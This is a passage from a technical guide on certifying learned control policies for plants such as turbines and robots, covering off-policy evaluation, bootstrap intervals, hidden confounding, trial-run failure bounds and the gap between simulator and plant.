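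In a small example by Luis and colleagues with two unknown probabilities, the variance at the start state is 15.7 (a standard deviation of 4.0), while the bound by Zhou and colleagues gives 21.3 (4.6). Their purpose is to guide exploration, where an overestimate wastes trials on states with little left to learn. An overestimate only makes an acceptance test more conservative.

However, the result assumes that no run visits the same state twice. Luis and colleagues call this unrestrictive, because one can add the time step to the state, so that "running at step 3" and "running at step 4" become different states. They also assume that the errors of the transition probabilities in different states are independent. Together, these assumptions give the plant an independent p for each time step. For action A, the correct σ is 1.19, but the equation yields 0.39, almost the same as DUIPI, and the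 supposed upper bound of Zhou and colleagues is only 0.43. The theorem is correct under its assumptions, but a plant that holds an operating point for hours does not satisfy them.

For continuous systems, Hans found no straightforward way to extend V − ξσ to neural Q-functions. He instead estimates the finished policy's value a second time with another type of model, an ensemble of regression trees. The trees make different errors from the network that produced the policy, so their estimates are less likely to confirm its mistakes. On his benchmarks, these estimates were a good guide to the policies' true quality. However, they have no σ, so they give no guaranteed performance.

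### Checking interval coverage

A performance bound computed at 97.7% confidence should hold in 97.7% of cases. Schneegass and colleagues tested this on systems with one or two states and two actions. They drew many random systems from the prior, weighted each by how well it explained a fixed set of observations, and compared the resulting distribution of a policy's performance with the computed bounds. The two agreed approximately, and the distributions were close to normal. But they gave the method the same prior that generated the systems, which no engineer has in practice.

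For action A the check can be exact, because there are only 51 possible logs, from 0 successes to 50. For each log, we compute the bound at ξ = 2 and check whether it lies below the true value. The interval coverage is the total probability of the logs for which it does.

| Method (promised rate 97.7%) | Coverage if true p = 0.90 | Coverage if true p = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Full covariance, relative frequencies | 96.6% | 63.6% |
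| Full covariance, prior with α = 1 | 99.5% | 100% |
| DUIPI, relative frequencies | 75.0% | 63.6% |
| DUIPI, prior with α = 1 | 88.8% | 100% |

With relative frequencies, the full method is nearly right for the plant that trips in one step out of ten but badly wrong for the more reliable plant. All of its failures at p = 0.98 come from logs without trips, for which it gives a value of 10 with no uncertainty, while the true value is 8.3. A prior with α = 1 fixes this but makes the bound somewhat too conservative. With the prior from the maze experiments, α = 0.01, the bound after 50 successes is 9.6, which is still too high, and the coverage remains at 63.6%. The choice of prior can therefore matter as much as the choice between the full matrix and DUIPI, and it adds no computing time.

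Neural estimates of uncertainty are harder to check. Luis and colleagues evaluated theirs by how quickly an algorithm learned when it used them to explore. Exploration only requires σ to be larger where more remains to be learned, so σ can be wrong by a constant factor without doing much harm. Good exploration results are therefore weak evidence that σ is accurate enough to support a guarantee about a policy's value.

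Engineers often test a learned model by its one-step predictions on unseen data. For example, a temperature range predicted with 90% probability should contain the actual temperature in 90% of cases. This test is useful, but it mainly checks how well the model captures inherent randomness. For action A, it cannot detect parameter uncertainty at all. A model with p fixed at 0.9 and a model with a distribution over p that averages 0.9 both predict that the plant will keep running with probability 0.9, so they get the same score on any single-step test. Their predictions differ only over longer runs. The model with uncertain p gives two successes in a row a probability of 0.812 instead of 0.810, and this small difference compounds into a σ of 1.19 for the value.

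The engineer can test the whole procedure on simulated plants. The steps are to choose a plant model that could be true, generate a log of the same size and with the same controller as the real one, learn the policy and compute its bound exactly as planned, and compare the bound with the policy's true value in the simulation. With 200 repetitions, the standard error of a coverage near 97.7% is about one percentage point. This takes little computation for a table but much more for an ensemble, which has to be trained 200 times. Because each repetition includes the learning step, the test also captures the effect of selecting the policy from the same data used to compute its bound. The simulated plants should include some that are better behaved than the log suggests and some with a rare fault that the log does not contain, since relative frequencies would have passed a test that used only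 plants with p = 0.9.

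## Testing a policy on data recorded under another controller

The bounds from uncertainty propagation use the same log that produced the policy, so they do not account for the selection effect. An engineer can remove this effect by holding out part of the log and testing the finished policy on it. But the existing controller was running the plant when the data were recorded, so the log shows only what followed that controller's actions. Off-policy evaluation estimates a new policy's expected return from such a log without running the policy.

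The two-state turbine example shows why the test data have to be separate. The learning algorithm chose the inferior lean policy because nine of the ten recorded attempts had quiet outcomes. Any evaluation method that uses the same ten attempts repeats the error. Ten new attempts would contain seven quiet outcomes on average, and nine or more only 15% of the time.

The engineer should split the log by whole runs, and preferably by whole weeks, because runs from the same day share fuel, weather and sensor drift. Any data used to choose the policy belongs on the training side, including data used to compare candidates with different network sizes or reward weights. The split leaves the algorithm with less data to learn from. Retraining on the full log after a successful test would make use of all the data, but it would produce a different policy, which has not passed any test.

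### Reweighting the recorded runs

Let μ(a|s) be the probability with which the existing controller takes action a in state s, and π(a|s) the probability under the new policy. The probability of a complete run is a product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the plant's probabilities for the transitions. The plant is the same under both policies, so its factors cancel in the ratio:

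$$w=\frac{P_\pi(\text{run})}{P_\mu(\text{run})}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\mu(a_t|s_t)}.$$

Importance sampling multiplies the return R of each recorded run by its weight w and takes the average. This gives the right answer on average because

$$E_\mu[wR]=\sum_{\text{runs}}P_\mu(\text{run})\,\frac{P_\pi(\text{run})}{P_\mu(\text{run})}\,R(\text{run})=\sum_{\text{runs}}P_\pi(\text{run})\,R(\text{run})=V^\pi.$$

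For example, if the existing controller runs lean in 20% of quiet steps and the new policy would do so in 60%, each quiet step multiplies the weight by 3 if the existing controller ran lean and halves it if not. The calculation does not use the plant's transition probabilities, which made uncertainty propagation difficult. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) note in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* that their results also hold for policies that react to partial observations of the state.

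The method requires that the existing controller at least occasionally take every action the new policy might. Many industrial controllers don't meet this requirement, because they always take the same action in the same state. If the new policy is deterministic too, a recorded run has weight 1 if the two policies agree at every step and weight 0 otherwise, so the estimate counts only runs that the new policy would not have changed. Thomas and colleagues prove that, as long as no return is negative, missing actions can only lower the expected estimate. A lower bound therefore remains valid, but it may be far too low to be useful.

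Importance sampling is unreliable over long runs, even if the existing controller is randomised. Suppose that the existing controller chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the new policy always takes the first. Each step on which they agree doubles the run's weight, and a single disagreement makes it 0. After 20 steps, the weight is 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 with a probability of about one in a million, and otherwise 0. The average weight is 1, as it should be, but in a log of 1,000 runs, every weight is almost certainly 0, and so is the estimate. If one run does have a positive weight, the estimate is more than 1,000 times that run's return.

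Smaller differences between the policies only delay the problem. If the new policy takes the first action 60% of the time, the ratio at each step is 1.2 or 0.8, and the mean square of the weight grows by a factor of 1.04 per step. It reaches 2.2 after 20 steps, 50 after 100 and about 10¹⁷ after 1,000. A turbine controller that makes one decision a minute reaches 1,000 steps in 17 hours.

Two common variants of importance sampling reduce this noise. Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward only by the ratios up to that step, so later decisions add no noise to earlier rewards. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs, which introduces some bias but keeps the estimate within the range of the observed returns. In the coin example, neither variant can help estimate the rewards at step 20, because the log contains no information about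 them.

### A lower bound from weighted returns

An acceptance test needs a bound as well as an estimate. The textbook way to get one is Hoeffding's inequality. If the n weighted returns X lie between 0 and b, then with probability at least 1 − δ

$$V^\pi\ge\bar X-b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Hoeffding's inequality gives a poor lower bound when b, the largest possible weighted return, is very large. Thomas and colleagues illustrate this with the mountain car, a standard simulation in which a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley. They scaled the returns to lie between 0 and 1 and recorded 100,000 runs of 20 steps. The average weighted return was 0.191 and the largest observed was 316, but the largest possible was over a billion. At 95% confidence, the inequality gave a lower bound of −5,831,000 on the expected return, which cannot be negative.

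Their solution is to truncate. They choose a threshold c and replace every weighted return above c by c itself. This can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the truncated mean is also a lower bound on the true one. With Y = min(X, c) and S² for the sample variance of Y, the bound is

$$V^\pi\ge\bar Y-\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}-\sqrt{\frac{2S^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The threshold c now replaces the billion in the bound. A high threshold makes the second term large, while a low one reduces the mean too much. For the mountain car, the best value was around 100. The proof requires that c not depend on the data used to compute the bound, so Thomas and colleagues choose c using a twentieth of the runs and compute the bound from the rest. The resulting bound was 0.154. The same type of inequality without truncation gave −129,703, and an older inequality by Anderson, which depends on the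 largest observed value, gave 0.055.

Their second experiment used data from a large company's website to build a simulator of its visitors. In the simulator, a policy picks one of two classes of advertisement at each of 20 steps and receives a reward of 1 for a click. The existing policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per run and the new one 0.086, or 12% more. With 2 million runs recorded under the existing policy, the 95% lower bound on the new policy's performance was 0.077, just above the existing policy's performance. Another 3 million runs raised the bound to 0.0803.

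A website with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day can supply that many runs within weeks. If each run is a day of turbine operation, a fleet of 100 turbines would need 55 years to record 2 million of them. Rare clicks are only part of the reason so many runs are needed, since a few thousand runs of the new policy itself would reveal the same difference if clicks came independently. Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016) conclude in *Bootstrapping with Models* that the method needs too much data for settings such as robotics, where data are scarce. The method gives the engineer a guarantee that holds at any sample size, provided that the runs are independent and the weights are correct. The methods below need less data but lack such a guarantee.

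### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the product of ratios by working backwards from the last step of a run. At the last step H, the remaining return is just the reward, so a regression of the recorded rewards on states and actions gives an estimate of the Q-function for that step. For each earlier step h, the regression target for a recorded transition is

$$y=r+\sum_{a'}\pi(a'|s')\,\hat Q_{h+1}(s',a'),$$

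which is the recorded reward plus the predicted return if the new policy takes over from the next state. After the first step, the engineer averages the Q-function over the start states and the new policy's first actions to get the estimated value. Hao, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference*, point out that the calculation does not require the existing controller's probabilities. The regression can use a table, a weighted sum of features or a neural network. With a table, it gives the same result as estimating a model from the log and computing the policy's value in it.

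In large samples, the variance of the tabular estimate from n runs is approximately

$$\frac1n\sum_{h}E_\mu\!\left[\left(\frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_h^{\mu}(s,a)}\right)^{2}\mathrm{Var}\big(r+V_{h+1}(s')\,\big|\,s,a\big)\right],$$

where d_h is the probability that a policy is in state s and takes action a at step h. This formula comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*. It contains ratios too, but they compare how often the two policies visit a state and action, not how likely they are to produce a whole run, and the steps add up instead of multiplying.

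In the coin example, suppose the actions affect the rewards but not which states the plant visits. The ratio at each step is then 2 for the first action and 0 for the second, with a mean square of 2. Fitted Q-evaluation needs about twice as many runs as a trial of the new policy, regardless of how long the runs are. But if the plant reaches the next state only when the controller takes the first action, only about one recorded run in a million reaches the end, the ratio at step 20 is 2²⁰ again, and fitted Q-evaluation has no advantage. A turbine that returns to the same few operating points regardless of the actions taken is closer to the first case.

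The method assumes that the regression can represent the result of applying a Bellman step to any function it can represent. A table always meets this condition if the state is complete, but a straight-line fit to a curved Q-function does not, and its errors build up from step to step however much data there are. The intervals in the next section do not include this error, because they describe only the scatter of the estimate around the value it would approach with unlimited data.

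### Three ways to resample a log

To turn the estimate into an interval, an engineer would ideally record many logs of the same size and look at the scatter of the estimates. The bootstrap imitates this with the one log available. It draws K runs at random from the K recorded runs, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. It then repeats fitted Q-evaluation on the new set and notes how far the result lies from the original estimate. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Policy Fitted Q-Evaluation with Differentiable Function Approximators*, set out the remaining steps. After many repetitions, the engineer takes the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles q of these errors and subtracts them from the estimate:

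$$\left[\hat v-q_{97.5\%},\;\hat v-q_{2.5\%}\right].$$

The upper quantile of the resampled estimates sets the lower limit, because if resampled estimates are often 2 higher than the original estimate, the original may well be 2 higher than the truth.

An engineer can evaluate the new policy and the existing controller on each resampled log and subtract one value from the other. The differences give an interval for the improvement that accounts for the correlation between the two estimates. Hao and colleagues estimated such correlations in a simulator of sepsis treatment, using neural networks and 300 or 500 simulated patients. As they expected, the correlation fell as the two treatment policies became less similar.

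Resampling single transitions draws on more data points than resampling whole runs, but it treats the steps of a run as independent. Suppose each run uses one batch of fuel, which shifts every reward in that run up or down by 0.5. Ten runs of 100 steps contain 1,000 transitions but only ten batches. The standard error of the average reward is 0.5/√10 = 0.16, and resampling whole runs gives roughly this value. Resampling transitions gives 0.5/√1,000 = 0.016, which is ten times too small.

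The error can also go the other way. In cliff-walking, a standard test problem, an agent crosses a grid along the edge of a cliff. It loses 1 point for each step and 50 for a fall, and a run ends at the goal or with a fall. Hao and colleagues compared the resampled errors with the true ones, which they obtained by simulating many logs. Resampling whole runs closely reproduced the true distribution, while resampling transitions produced an irregular and wrong one. Wang and colleagues measured the effect on intervals for a policy that had recorded the log. With ten runs, the average width of the 95% intervals was 117 when they resampled transitions and 20 when they resampled whole runs. A likely reason is that ten whole runs always contain ten endings, while a random draw of transitions can easily contain as few as four or as many as 17. When a draw contains few endings, the model estimated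 from it lets the agent continue for longer and lose more points.

The third way is to regenerate runs. Wang and colleagues estimate a model by counting the recorded transitions, then simulate the existing controller in it until they have as many new runs as the log contains. They evaluate the new policy on this simulated log and repeat the simulation many times. If the existing controller's probabilities are unknown, they estimate those from the log too. The advantage is that the log can consist of fragments of runs, because the estimated model joins transitions from different runs. In the fuel example, however, this method fails in the same way as resampling transitions, unless the state includes the fuel batch.

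Wang and colleagues tested all three on a cliff-walking grid where the agent often moves in an unintended direction. They evaluated a near-optimal policy using logs from a controller that acts at random a tenth of the time. Each table entry gives the share of nominal 95% intervals that contained the true value, followed by the intervals' average width.

| Recorded runs | Whole runs resampled | Transitions resampled | Runs regenerated |
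|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 93%, 944 | 99%, 2,370 | 72%, 687 |
| 100 | 99%, 66.5 | 100%, 264 | 86%, 95.9 |
| 200 | 94%, 5.6 | 90%, 5.5 | 88%, 5.6 |
| 500 | 93%, 3.5 | 95%, 3.5 | 95%, 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 94%, 2.5 | 95%, 2.5 | 94%, 2.5 |

Each percentage comes from 100 repetitions, so the standard error is about two points when the true rate is 95%. The difference between 93% and 95% is therefore within sampling error, but 72% is a clear failure. With 50 runs, no method gives the engineer a useful interval. An interval 944 wide is too wide to use when the penalty for a fall is 50, though it does show that the log is too small. The regenerated runs give an interval that is nearly as useless and also misses the true value more than a quarter of the time. With 500 runs or more, the choice of method makes little difference.

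Wang and colleagues conclude that regenerating runs consistently outperforms resampling whole runs in small samples recorded under another controller, but one of their two test problems contradicts this. In cliff walking with 100 runs, the regenerated intervals were wider on average and less reliable. The other problem supports the claim. It has two states and ten steps, and the existing controller takes both actions equally often, so the log covers everything the new policy might do. With 100 runs, the regenerated intervals had an average width of 1.36 and contained the true value 93% of the time, compared with 1.53 and 92% for resampling whole runs. Regenerating runs therefore seems worthwhile when the log covers the new policy's actions well, although the engineer needs it least in that case.

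Hao and colleagues found that the bootstrap's intervals were too narrow with ten runs, and they recommend it for more than 50. The table suggests that no fixed number of runs is safe, because the number needed depends on how often the runs reach the states that matter. All three methods also treat events missing from the log as impossible, as relative frequencies do. If a log of action A contains no trip, neither does any resampled or regenerated version of it, and the interval shrinks to a single value that is too high.

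### Adding synthetic runs

If real runs are scarce, an engineer might train a generative model on them and use it to produce thousands more. Simply pooling the real and synthetic runs is dangerous. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this in a sepsis simulator where the new policy's true value was −0.56. The pooled 95% interval ran from −0.002 to 0.006, missing the true value because the synthetic runs removed nearly all the scatter without correcting the model's error.

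PERRY corrects the model with real data. It consists of two methods, of which DR-PPI estimates the policy's average value over all start states. The engineer trains the generative model on half of the log, simulates N runs of the new policy in it, and uses the m runs in the other half for a correction:

$$\hat V=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde R_i+\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(w_jR_j-\bar R_j\right).$$

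Here R̃ is the return of a synthetic run, wR is the weighted return of a real one, and R̄ is the average return of synthetic runs that start in the same state as the real run. If the model overestimates every return by 1, the first term is 1 too high and the correction subtracts 1. The two halves of the log then swap roles, and the final estimate averages the two results.

The formula also implies that synthetic data can remove only the variance that comes from differences between start states. The weights keep their full variance, and if every run begins in the same state, the synthetic terms cancel and leave ordinary importance sampling. The results fit this explanation. In the sepsis simulator, the reported interval was 1.19 wide, compared with about 1.5 for importance sampling. For a simulated running robot, the width was about 282 with either method, and in an inventory problem the gain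 was below 1%. Over repeated experiments in four settings, 96% to 98% of the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value. To limit the size of the weights, Mandyam and colleagues suggest clipping them at the square root of the number of runs, which adds a bias that their theory does not account for.

The other method, CP-Gen, gives an interval for a single start state, such as one of the load points named in an acceptance criterion. It compares each real run with synthetic runs from the same start and uses the spread of the differences as a margin around the synthetic average. Because each difference is between single runs, the margin includes inherent randomness. In the inventory problem, the intervals averaged about 5,600 wide for a state whose true value was −413.

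Both methods need the existing controller's action probabilities, which an engineer often has to estimate from the log. In the inventory problem, the controller chose among 11 actions with equal probability. Mandyam and colleagues raised the assumed probability of five actions by a fixed amount and lowered that of five others by the same amount. A change of 0.01 reduced DR-PPI's coverage from 96% to 90%, and a change of 0.03 reduced it to 72%. Small errors have this large an effect because they compound at each step when the weight is calculated. Adding 0.01 to a probability of 1/11 raises it by 11%, which over 20 steps can make a weight wrong by a factor of eight.

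### What operators know and the log does not contain

So far, the existing controller has based its actions only on recorded information, but human operators also use information that isn't recorded. Suppose that the burner of the two-state turbine is fouled in half of the quiet steps, at random, and that no sensor measures this. Lean running keeps the turbine quiet with probability 0.9 if the burner is clean and 0.5 if it is fouled. A policy that always runs lean therefore has p = 0.7 and a value of 9.45, compared with 10 for holding the fuel setting.

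The operators can hear the fouling, so they run lean in 90% of the steps with a clean burner and 10% of those with a fouled one. Nine tenths of the recorded lean steps therefore come from a clean burner, and the estimate of p from the log is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86. The lean policy appears to be worth 10.66, which is better than holding. With 10,000 recorded attempts, the 95% interval runs from about 10.60 to 10.72, far from the true value, and more data would narrow the interval without correcting the error.

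This is hidden confounding, in which an unrecorded cause affects both the choice of action and its outcome. Fitted Q-evaluation gives 10.66 because it learns from the recorded outcomes, and the estimates from all three kinds of bootstrap scatter around that figure. A generative model trained on the log also gives 10.66, as does importance sampling with action probabilities estimated from the log, which are 0.5 for lean running. Uncertainty propagation has the same fault. Since all these methods have the same error, comparing them will not reveal it.

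Importance sampling can still work if the log contains the actual probability of each action at the moment of choice. In the example, these are 0.9 and 0.1. A lean step with a fouled burner then gets nine times the weight of one with a clean burner, which restores the correct average of 0.7. A computer can record such probabilities, although people cannot report them for their own choices. If an automatic controller selects every action from logged inputs, or adds random variation of a known size, its choices introduce no hidden confounding. An engineer should therefore find out who or what chose the actions in the log and mark every manual override. Excluding the overridden periods can make the remaining data look too good, because operators tend to intervene when something is wrong. Wang and colleagues mention work by Shi and colleagues (2024) on intervals for confounded logs, but any such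 method needs assumptions about the missing cause that nobody can confirm from the log alone.

### Checks before believing an interval

The first check is data support. The engineer can simulate the new policy in the estimated model and count how often each state-action combination it visits occurs in the log. If a tenth of the policy's steps fall on combinations with fewer than ten records, the interval depends heavily on how the method treats missing data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), a survey, describes coverage of the policy's states as a prerequisite for learning from recorded data, and advises against deployment until it is adequate. High counts do not prove that support is adequate, however, because the estimated model comes from the same log, so the simulated policy never enters a state that the plant has not already visited.

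PERRY's test on hospital records shows how easily support can be in doubt. Mandyam and colleagues used records of patients who received lower doses of potassium to evaluate the policy that gave other patients higher doses. Because dose separates the groups, the lower-dose records can contain few, if any, examples of what the higher-dose policy would do. The researchers took the higher-dose group's average outcome as the policy's true value, which is a fair standard only if no unrecorded difference between the groups affects the outcome.

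For importance sampling, the effective sample size summarises how unevenly the weights are spread:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals the number of runs, n, if all the weights are equal, and 1 if a single run has all the weight. Suppose that at each step the new policy takes one of two actions with probability 60%, and the existing controller takes it with probability 50%. Then 1,000 runs of 20 steps have an effective sample size of about 456, and 1,000 runs of 100 steps only about 20. The effective sample size can also be misleadingly high because the runs with enormous weights have not occurred yet. The average weight helps to detect this, because its expected value is 1. If the average over the log is 0.3, the log probably lacks the runs that matter most for evaluating the new policy.

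Comparing estimators also helps, because they fail for different reasons. Importance sampling suffers from large weights, while methods based on a model or a regression suffer from a poor fit. For the simulated running robot, Mandyam and colleagues estimated a value of 1,424 from their generative model alone, while the importance-sampling interval ran from 1,814 to 2,096. The true value was 1,976. An engineer who did not know the true value could still have seen that at least one of the two was wrong. A third estimator, which combined importance weights with a learned Q-function, gave an interval about 10³¹ wide, so its regression had evidently failed. Agreement between estimators is weaker evidence than disagreement, because they all use the same log.

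The last check is how many policies the engineer has tested. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents an algorithm that returns a policy below a chosen performance requirement with probability at most δ. The paper also applied the algorithm repeatedly and gave 2δ as the upper bound on the error probability over k rounds. Thomas (2017) corrected this bound to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. The corrected bound follows from Boole's inequality, by which the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. With 20 candidates and a total error probability of at most 5%, each test can therefore have an error probability of at most 0.25%.

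For a normally distributed estimate, this moves the lower bound from 1.64 to 2.81 standard deviations below the estimate. A bootstrap needs several thousand repetitions to locate a quantile that far out, so the 100 that Wang and colleagues used for their intervals would not be enough. The correction also assumes that all 20 policies were final before the engineer opened the test data. If the engineer changes a policy because of its test result and retests it on the same data, those data have become training data, and dividing δ by a larger number does not make the test valid. It is usually better to choose one candidate using the training data and use the test data once.

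## Testing a policy by trial runs

In a trial run, the new policy controls the system, so the engineer does not have to reweight data, and operators' unrecorded knowledge cannot distort the result. Runs on the plant take time, and a bad policy can do damage. Simulator runs avoid most of that time and risk, but they measure only how well the policy controls the simulator. The same statistical methods apply to both kinds of run, provided that nobody changes the policy during the test.

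### How many runs a failure limit takes

Suppose that each run either fails or succeeds, that the runs are independent, and that all of them have the same failure probability p. The engineer makes N runs and counts k failures. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the value of p at which a result this good would have a probability of only δ:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{N}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{N-j}=\delta.$$

The bound falls below the true failure probability in at most a fraction δ of such tests, whatever that probability is. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) describes the bound as impossible to improve without adding random numbers to the calculation.

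With zero failures, the equation reduces to (1 − p)^N = δ. To certify a failure limit p*, the engineer therefore needs

$$N\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-p^*)}$$

runs without a failure. For a limit of 5% at 90% confidence, this is ln 0.1/ln 0.95 = 44.9, so 45 runs are enough. For a limit of 0.1% at 95% confidence, it is 2,995 runs. At 95% confidence, the bound after N clean runs is roughly 3/N, which *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robot control, works out as 13.9% after 20 trials and 5.8% after 50.

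Each failure makes the test longer. The table's middle column comes from *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026). The last column comes from the same equation and is rounded in every row below the first.

| Observed failures | Runs to certify 5% at 90% confidence | Runs to certify 0.1% at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 77 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 105 | 6,290 |
| 3 | 132 | 7,750 |
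| 10 | 306 | 16,960 |

A policy's failure rate has to be far below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing with the minimum number of runs. A policy with a true failure rate of 1% gets through 45 runs without a failure only 64% of the time. In the 2,995-run test, a policy whose failure rate is half the limit passes 22% of the time, and one whose rate is a tenth of the limit passes 74% of the time.

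For the turbine, the acceptance criterion limited emergency shutdowns to one in a thousand day-long runs from each of three load points and set a requirement for the return from each. For all six conditions to hold together with 95% confidence, each can have an error probability of at most 0.05/6. Verifying the shutdown limit alone then requires 4,786 runs without a shutdown from each load point, which would take one turbine 39 years of operation.

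### Independent runs and early stopping

*Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated through shared setups, operators or continuous operation. Suppose an engineer makes five runs on each of nine mornings, and the outcome depends entirely on how well somebody calibrated the sensors that morning. The 45 runs then provide only nine independent observations. If none of them fails, the upper bound on the failure probability at 90% confidence is 22.6%, rather than the 5% that 45 independent runs would give. In a simulator, the engineer can ensure independence by drawing a new start state and new disturbances for every run, as GS and colleagues do.

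The engineer must also fix N in advance for the formula to hold. GS and colleagues suggest saving runs by extending a test only while certification still looks feasible, but the Clopper–Pearson bound does not account for this. If an engineer checks the results after 45, 77, 105 and 132 runs and accepts the policy as soon as they meet the table's criterion, a policy with a true failure rate of exactly 5% passes about 20% of the time, twice the intended error rate. More checks would raise that percentage further.

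A betting test lets the engineer check the results after every run. Chen and Weng (2026) explain the principle in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*. To rule out a failure rate of 5% or more, the engineer starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets on the success of each run at odds that would be fair if the failure rate were exactly 5%. If the rate is 5% or more, the wealth has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10, so the engineer can accept the policy once the wealth reaches that level. An engineer who stakes everything on each run reaches 10 after 45 clean runs, as in the fixed test, but loses it all at the first failure. Staking half the wealth each time takes 89 clean runs, but a failure only halves the wealth, so the test can continue.

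### CORE-RL's joint failure measure

GS and colleagues designed CORE-RL for buyers who receive a policy from a vendor as sealed software. The buyer can feed it states and observe its actions but cannot see how it works. They tried the procedure on three environments from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks with safety costs. SafetyAnt has a walking robot, while SafetyCar and SafetyPointGoal have robots that must reach a goal. They trained four policies in each environment, one per algorithm: PPO, TRPO, and a Lagrangian version of each that penalises safety costs during training. They tested each of the 12 policies in 10,000 runs per setting and required a failure rate of at most 5%.

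A run counts as a failure if the robot misses its task or if its total safety cost exceeds a budget of 100. Testing the two conditions separately can mislead, because a policy can pass the safety test in every run and still miss its task in most of them. On SafetyAnt without noise, the PPO policy exceeded the budget in 97.5% of runs. With sensor noise it never exceeded the budget, presumably because runs that end early accumulate little cost, but it missed its task in 86% of runs.

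The joint measure also catches policies whose separate failure rates are acceptable but whose combined rate is too high. The TRPO-Lagrangian policy on SafetyCar missed its task in 1.64% of runs and exceeded the budget in 3.00%, with upper bounds of 1.95% and 3.41%. The policy would have passed either test alone. But the two kinds of failure hardly ever occurred in the same run, so the joint failure rate was 4.60%, with an upper bound of 5.10%, and CORE-RL rejected the policy.

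That bound includes a correction for multiple tests. GS and colleagues tested each policy at nine combinations of sensor and actuator noise and wanted all nine bounds to hold at once with 90% confidence, so each could have an error probability of only 0.1/9, or 1.1%. Without the correction, the SafetyCar bound would have been about 4.88%, and the policy would have passed. It was rejected because 10,000 runs were too few to show that the true failure rate is below 5%, which doesn't mean the rate is above 5%. At the same observed rate, about 16,000 runs would have been enough. With Gaussian noise on its actuators, the same policy failed slightly less often (4.44% and 4.35% at the two noise levels) and passed. Since the standard error is 0.2 percentage points, the difference is probably due to chance rather than to the noise.

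Two of the 12 policies passed in nominal conditions, without added noise, and both were trained with TRPO-Lagrangian. The upper bound was 1.04% for the SafetyAnt policy and 3.28% for the SafetyPointGoal policy. This is weak evidence for the algorithm, because GS and colleagues used a single random seed and another training run could produce a worse policy. The evidence for the two policies themselves is good, but it depends on the safety budget. The upper bound for the SafetyPointGoal policy, averaged over nine settings with small disturbances, was 3.3% with a budget of 100 and 19.9% with a budget of 50. A buyer should therefore set the budget before the test, based on what the equipment can tolerate.

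The correction also covers only the nine settings of one policy and one type of noise. An engineer who wants every bound to hold when choosing among four policies must divide the error probability by 36.

### A lower bound on the mean return

For the average return, the engineer can use Hoeffding's inequality again, now with a weight of 1 for every return. If the runs are independent and every possible return lies between a and b, then with confidence 1 − δ the true mean is at most

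$$(b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

below the average return in the test. The inequality makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The limits a and b must hold for every return that could occur, so the engineer has to derive them from the reward function and not from the lowest and highest returns in the test.

In the two-state turbine example, the reward per step is between 0 and 1.2, so with γ = 0.9 the return lies between 0 and 12. At 95% confidence, the bound after 45 runs is 2.2 below the average. Reducing this margin to 0.5 takes 863 runs.

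The method works badly when the assumed range of returns is too wide, as the results of CORE-RL show. On SafetyPointGoal with light actuator noise, the PPO policy had a mean return of 26.45 over 10,000 runs, but its guaranteed lower bound was −273.54. The formula gives this margin of 300 if the assumed range is about 20,000. With heavier noise on both sensors and actuators, the policy's mean return fell to 2.01 and its failure rate rose from 11% to 48%, yet the lower bound only fell to −297.98. A buyer could not tell from the bounds that the policy had become much worse. On SafetyAnt, the same margin mattered little because the TRPO-Lagrangian policy had a mean return of 2,863 and a lower bound of 2,563.

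Adding runs would narrow the margin, but with a range of 20,000, a margin of 1 would take 900 million runs. If the buyer could show that no return is below −50, and counted every return above 50 as 50, the range would be 100 and the margin 1.5. The bound would still be valid, as it was when the off-policy test truncated weighted returns. The buyer could also use the sample-variance bound from that test. If the returns had a standard deviation of 10, it would put the SafetyPointGoal bound at about 2 even with the range of 20,000.

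A policy can fail often even when the bound on its mean is good. The rejected SafetyCar policy had an average safety cost of 28.9 with an upper bound of 43.9, far below the budget of 100, but it exceeded that budget in 3% of runs.

### From the simulator to the plant

A simulator can run thousands of trials overnight, so simulated tests are usually limited by errors in the simulator rather than by the number of runs. Some of these errors have nothing to do with physics. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) describes a benchmark of 200 robot tasks, five of which registered as successes after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy had done anything meaningful. A policy that does nothing would have scored 2.5%. The researchers excluded those five tasks and checked every remaining success on video.

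Errors in the physics are harder to remove. Suppose 2,995 simulator runs without a failure show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate in the simulator is at most 0.1%. The engineer then repeats 50 of them on the plant from the same start states, and every outcome matches. Plant and simulator could still disagree in up to 5.8% of runs, at 95% confidence. Adding the two bounds gives a maximum failure rate of 5.9% on the plant, with only 90% confidence. The 50 plant runs alone, all without failure, give a bound of 5.8% at 95% confidence. Certifying a very low failure rate on the plant by this method would take about as many plant runs as testing the policy there directly.

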